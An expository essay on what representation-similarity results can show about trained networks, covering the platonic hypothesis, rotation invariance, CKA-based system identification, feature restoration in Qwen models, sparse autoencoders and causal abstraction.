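Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) challenge the platonic hypothesis in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They argue that the usual test is too easy because it uses only 1,024 image–caption pairs. If a collection contains just a few cars, an image encoder and a text encoder will both place those cars nearest to each other. In a larger collection, the image encoder can place a car nearest to one in the same pose, while the text encoder places its caption nearest to one about the same model of car.

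They repeated the test with DINOv2 and OpenLlama, a language model, while enlarging the collection. The mutual 10-NN score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. When they counted only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Agreement between two image encoders or two language models stayed stable, so enlarging the collection does not by itself lower the score. The score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times chance, but encoders that differed only by a rotation would score 1 at any collection size.

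Agreement between images and text remained stable as the collection grew if the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of its size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange examples within them differently. They also found that gains from stronger language models level off for recent models and that richer captions did not produce fine-grained agreement.

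EPFL's Brbic Lab had earlier defended a weaker form of the hypothesis. When the lab corrected for model size, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but significant agreement about local neighbourhoods remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about 1,000 are not very local, so the remaining agreement may also reflect broad categories.

This criticism applies to Balestriero and LeCun's score of 0.184, which comes from the same 1,024 pairs, and they do not address it directly. They also tested 5,000 pairs from COCO, where the good-view encoder scored 0.161 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.108, but they did not test millions of pairs. Their results show that agreement depends on the training pairs as well as on scale, so low agreement between today's models is not necessarily permanent.

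Their theory also allows encoders to agree on broad features but not on details. Directions with large spectral gaps should align first, and in their Flickr experiment the correlation between image and text features fell from 0.70 in the leading direction to about 0.1 by the sixtieth. Better image-caption pairs might extend the agreement to more directions, but a caption still can't determine details that it leaves out.

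## What can such results tell us about what a trained network has learned?

If a theorem guarantees that a student's hidden features equal its teacher's up to a rotation, we can learn some things about the teacher by inspecting only the student, such as which inputs have hidden features that are close together. Other findings about the student, such as what its seventh neuron responds to, may not hold for the teacher.

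### Which claims survive a rotation?

Consider a layer with two neurons. The first is 1 when a text is in French, the second is 1 when the text mentions a dog, and both are otherwise 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, use a 45-degree rotation to show how readable neurons like these can become mixed:

| Text | Original neurons | Rotated neurons |
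|---|---|---|
| Neither French nor about a dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| French only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Dog only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| French, with a dog | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

In the original layer, one neuron indicates French, and setting it to zero removes French and nothing else. In the rotated layer, both neurons respond to both French and dogs. Setting the first of these to zero turns "French only" into (0, 0.71), which is how that layer represents half French and half dog.

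The rotation loses no information. The distance between "French only" and "dog only" is 1.41 in both layers, and the original French neuron equals the sum of the two rotated neurons divided by √2. A linear probe (a linear model trained to predict a property from the features) would therefore detect French equally well in either layer. This remains true with little training data if training penalises the sum of the probe's squared weights, because a rotation doesn't change that sum.

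The rotation does change sparsity along the axes. If each property occurs independently in 10% of texts, the original layer has an average of 0.2 nonzero neurons per text, and the rotated layer has 0.37.

| Claim about a layer | Survives a rotation? | Survives any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs are closer together than two others | yes | no |
| The inputs form certain clusters, judged by distance | yes | no |
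| The features span a certain number of dimensions | yes | yes |
| A property depends only on the features' component in some k-dimensional subspace | yes | yes |
| Two such subspaces are perpendicular | yes | no |
| A linear probe can decode a property | yes | yes |
| A particular neuron stands for a particular property | no | no |
| Few neurons are active on each input | no | no |

A rotation moves subspaces and features together, so it preserves each subspace's dimension and the angles between subspaces. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition, in which a layer represents features along overlapping directions, by the angles between those directions. They don't define it by whether neurons respond to several features, because a rotation can produce such neurons even when the features don't overlap.

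### What can we infer from behaviour alone?

A property of the hidden features can be unchanged by every rotation and still not be determined by the function the network computes. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a general test. Within a chosen class of networks, we can infer a property of the hidden features from the function exactly when all networks that compute that function share the property.

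Whether a network's function determines a property of its hidden features depends on which networks we allow. Among all two-layer linear networks of a given width, the function does not determine the distances between features, because student B computes the teacher's function with different distances. Among balanced ones, it determines the distances but not the individual neurons. Among tanh networks of equal width without redundant neurons, it also determines the individual neurons, apart from their order and signs. The theorems in earlier sections can all be read as restricting the class of networks enough for the function to determine some property.

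Sevetlidis also describes a way to make properties fail, which is to append another quantity q(x) to any network's features h(x) and have the readout ignore it. The teacher in the running example, with features (2x1, x2), could be given features (2x1, x2, x3) and keep the same output. A probe would then decode x3 perfectly, although the network never uses it. The new network also has one more feature dimension, and its features change when x3 changes, but its output does not.

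A successful probe shows that information is available in a layer, not that the network uses it. Sevetlidis demonstrated this by adding a label for each image's visual style to an image classifier's features. On one dataset, OfficeHome, a probe's accuracy at identifying the style rose from 67% to 100%, while the classifier's predictions did not change. Because Sevetlidis added the label by hand, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training leaves unused information in a layer. Braun and colleagues' minimum-weight-norm linear networks contain no unused information, because removing the weights that carried it would reduce the sum of squared weights.

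A second experiment used networks that learned their features in training. Sevetlidis used five methods to train image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and selected models with similar accuracy, between 87.7% and 89.0%. The effective rank of the features, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, was about 36 with ordinary training and about 2 with two methods that compress the features. Rotating the features does not change their effective rank, but models with similar accuracy can evidently differ in it. These classifiers did not compute the same function, so the experiment illustrates the problem in practice without directly testing the criterion.

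The criterion also allows positive conclusions. If the readout never gives two different feature vectors the same output, then a change to the input leaves the features unchanged exactly when it leaves the output unchanged. For such a network, we could tell from the outputs alone whether mirroring an image changes its hidden features.

Anyone who can record a network's activations can measure their effective rank or probe accuracy directly. The criterion matters when generalising the result to other networks, because another network with the same behaviour may give a different measurement.

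### Can similarity scores identify a known network?

Neuroscientists often compare artificial networks with brain recordings and treat the most similar network as the best model of the brain. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested this method by replacing the brain recordings with activations from artificial networks whose architecture was known.

They used six image networks with different designs, including convolutional networks, a recurrent network and a transformer. Each served in turn as the target, and all six designs were candidates. The candidate with the same design as the target usually came from a separate training run. For each layer of the target, they recorded 3,000 neurons' responses to 3,200 images. They then scored each candidate by CKA and by how well a linear regression on its features predicted each target neuron's responses.

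The correct design had the highest regression score for most layers, but not for several layers of three of the networks. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the recurrent network CORnet-S scored highest. A neuroscientist using this score would have wrongly concluded that the target was recurrent. The correct design always had the highest CKA score, although some other designs scored nearly as high.

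It was harder to tell whether a target was a convolutional network or a transformer. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three new targets, leaving out candidates identical to the target. CKA showed no significant difference between the two groups in 7 of the 18 layers of ResNet34, a convolutional target, or in 7 of the 24 layers of a transformer target. Natural images distinguished the candidates better than textures and noise did.

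The theorems give a reason to expect such confusion. Linear identifiability, for example, holds even between networks with different architectures. If a convolutional network and a transformer both learned the target's features up to a rotation, each would have a CKA of 1 with the target, and no score that ignores rotations could distinguish them. Features are therefore weaker evidence of a network's architecture when different architectures learn similar ones.

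Later findings make both high and low scores harder to interpret. Koepke and colleagues' (2026) work on image and text models suggests that a high score on a few thousand images may reflect only broad categories. Theiss and colleagues (2026) proved that redundant neurons alone can produce a low score in ReLU networks, so a low score doesn't show that two networks compute different things.

### Restoring a model's features without restoring its function

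Han, whose rotation experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B is described in the first section, also ran the other test with a known answer. Han damaged the same language model by replacing some of its middle layers with random weights, then trained the damaged copy to match the original's features by maximising CKA at every layer. CKA recovered to about 0.99 on new texts similar to the training texts, but the copy's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was still 100 to 10,000 times that of the original.

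In a harder version, Han randomised all 24 layers, keeping only the token embeddings and the output matrix, and compared three training targets:

| Training target | CKA with the original | Perplexity relative to the original | Same most likely next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features (CKA) | 0.999 | about 3,000,000 times | about 0% |
| Outputs | 0.894 | 1.02 times | 99% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 times | 92% |

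This doesn't contradict the theorems, in which equal outputs imply matching features but not the converse. Student A's features have a CKA of 1 with the teacher's, but student A needs its own readout to compute the same function. If we attach the teacher's readout to student A's features (−x2, 2x1), the output is (−2x2, 2x1) instead of (4x1, x2). To preserve the function, the readout must rotate with the features. In a transformer, the same is true of every layer that reads the residual stream. CKA does not depend on these later weights, so training on CKA alone does not fit them to the features.

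Matching the outputs left CKA at only 0.894, which is also unsurprising, because Han's figure is an average over layers, and outputs constrain the earlier layers much less than the last one.

CKA can also miss small directions that the readout needs, since even a score of 0.999 allows an error of about 4.5% in the Gram matrix. Han rejects this explanation, arguing that any score that ignores rotations would have the same limitation, however finely it measured the geometry. The argument shows that a wrong rotation is enough to destroy the function, but small directions may also have been lost in these runs.

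Another of Han's experiments suggests that small errors can matter. Han perturbed some of the model's layers and transplanted them into an unperturbed copy. Transplants near the output failed even when CKA was about 1.00, which Han attributes to small mismatches that grow into large changes in the output. The perturbed layers came from a copy of the same model, so their features probably hadn't rotated much.

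A third possible cause is that the feature training matched only the last token of each text, whereas perplexity depends on every token. When Han matched outputs at the last token only, perplexity also stayed more than 700 times too high. To measure how much of the failure came from rotation, one could fit the best rotation from the restored features to the original ones at the last hidden layer, then apply the original readout.

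Han also found this result in an intact model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, when training it to match the features of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B through a fitted linear map. The smaller model's perplexity rose from 21 to over a million in all three runs. When it was trained on the larger model's outputs instead, its perplexity stayed at about 21.

### How to get from a rotation to individual features

Recovering individual features from rotated ones requires something that distinguishes the right axes from all the others. In tanh and ReLU layers, the nonlinearity can do this because it acts on each neuron separately. No such nonlinearity fixes the axes of a transformer's residual stream or a whitened encoder's output, so identifying the right axes there requires some other source of information.

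The distribution of the features can also reveal the axes. Suppose two independent factors are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives four points at the corners of a square. After a 45-degree rotation, the points are (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, since one is zero exactly when the other is not. Independent component analysis searches for independent coordinates, so here it recovers the original factors, up to order and sign.

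It fails if the factors are independent Gaussians of equal variance, because rotating their joint distribution leaves it unchanged, so the factors' axes can't be identified from it. Klindt and colleagues relied on this same assumption to prove that LeJEPA recovers the true factors up to a rotation, which makes its features linear in the factors.

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, get around this by looking at which parts of the observation each factor affects. Suppose an object's position affects two of three pixels, while the lighting affects all three. The factors then have five effects in total. If we mix position and lighting by a 45-degree rotation, each mixture affects all three pixels, which makes six. DSReg looks for the rotation with the fewest effects. Zheng and colleagues prove that this rotation recovers every factor up to order and sign if:

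- the features already equal the true factors up to a rotation
- no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed quantities
- the effects of different factors on the same observed quantity never cancel in a fixed combination.

The last condition excludes some very simple worlds. If x1 = z1 and x2 = z1 + z2, the factors z1 and z2 have three effects in total. The factors (z1 − z2)/√2 and (z1 + z2)/√2 also have three, because x2 depends only on the second, so counting effects doesn't distinguish the two descriptions. The condition holds only if the effects vary with the state of the world in different ways, so the process that produces the observations must be nonlinear whenever two factors influence the same quantity.

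In practice, DSReg estimates the effects with local linear regressions from the features to the observations, then minimises the sum of their absolute values instead of counting the nonzero ones. For image encoders trained from pixels, it recovered the factors about as well as a rotation fitted using their true values. Methods that used only the distribution of the features left the factors mixed. All the tests used simulated or rendered worlds whose factors the researchers knew, so it isn't clear how well the conditions hold for photographs or text.

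### Sparse dictionaries in language models

In language models, researchers most often use sparsity as the signal. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. The dictionary can contain many more directions than the layer has neurons, so it can describe features in superposition.

This method still works if the layer is rotated. Suppose an activation vector h equals Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions and z has few nonzero entries. Applying a rotation Q gives Qh = (QD)z, so the rotated dictionary QD describes the rotated layer with the same z. The number of active dictionary features therefore stays small, even though many more neurons may be active after the rotation.

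Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the dictionary is unique by training autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting weights. With 131,000 features for one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. The language model was the same each time, so the differences came entirely from the autoencoders. Runs differed less with an older type of autoencoder that penalises the sum of the activations than with a newer type that keeps a fixed number of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model uses.

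Other studies found more agreement. Shi and colleagues cite one in which 94% of the features in a dictionary of 3,072 had a close counterpart in a second run. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the dictionaries differ greatly in size and the studies may count matches differently. The survey also reports that Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the unstable features lie mostly in subspaces that do recur between runs. There, the autoencoders seem to learn the same subspace but different directions within it, which is again a freedom to change basis.

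A repeatable dictionary could still be wrong, since the sparsest description isn't always the true one. Consider a spelling example adapted from Chanin and colleagues (2025). Suppose a model has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". A faithful dictionary uses both for "short", with a total activation of 2. Another dictionary adds the S direction to its "short" direction and leaves the S feature inactive on that word. It reconstructs the activations just as well with a total of only 1, so it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. In a real dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a feature for words that begin with S was indeed inactive on "short".

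### Are subspaces enough?

Some researchers think a network can be explained without interpreting individual neurons or finding a unique dictionary. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the concepts in such explanations are typically spread over many neurons, and methods such as distributed alignment search look for them in linear subspaces. To test a proposed subspace, researchers run the network on one input, replace its activations' component in that subspace with the one from another input, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In the rotated two-neuron layer, swapping the component along (0.71, 0.71) between a French and an English text changes the language but not the dog feature. The test works equally well before and after the rotation.

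Some concepts also have no single natural direction. Shi and colleagues mention language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. Rotating the axes of that plane only changes the angle from which positions on the circle are measured.

Zheng and colleagues argue that subspaces are not enough for acting on a network. If one learned variable mixes the positions of a cup and a knife, a robot that changes this variable to move the cup may also move the knife. In their tests, controllers, image editors and monitors that could use only a few variables at a time all worked better after DSReg had separated the factors, while linear models that could use every variable did equally well before and after.

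I think the two sides are partly answering different questions. If we already know the concept and have labelled examples, we can find its direction in a rotated layer and move along it without disturbing the other concepts, so the neurons' axes don't matter. Discovering concepts that nobody has named requires a reason to prefer one set of directions to another, which a match up to a rotation doesn't provide. Knowing a subspace that contains both the cup and the knife narrows the search, but we still don't know how to move only the cup.

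### Why the allowed maps must be restricted

The features of any two networks match if we allow every possible map between them. Suppose each network assigns n different feature vectors to n inputs. Some function then maps each of the first network's vectors to the second network's vector for the same input, whatever the networks have learned. The match shows only that neither network assigned the same vector to two of the inputs.

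Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) show that testing an explanation with interventions doesn't remove this problem. They study explanations that map a network's activations to the variables of a simple algorithm, where changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. They prove that if the map can be any invertible function, it can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs give different activations.

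They then fitted flexible maps to language models with random weights, which couldn't complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to" with the right name. The maps still matched the models to an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy on the intervention test, because the maps themselves supplied the computation that the explanation attributed to the models. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so how complex the map must be does carry information about the model.

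This is a good reason to allow only linear maps or rotations. Rotations are safer when a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, because a linear map can then match almost anything, while a rotation fits only if the two sets of features have the same geometry.

Someone who allows only linear maps may underestimate what a network has learned, because networks may store information in ways that no linear map can read. In an example adapted from Shi and colleagues, one neuron stores two features of a text, French and dogs. Its value is 1 for French only, −1 for a dog only, and 0 for both or neither. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, a linear readout explains only half of the variance in either feature. A ReLU readout explains 99%, because it fails only on the rare texts with both.

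Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. One practical safeguard is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network of the same architecture and test both fits on new inputs. If the untrained network matches just as well, the match is not evidence of what the trained network learned.
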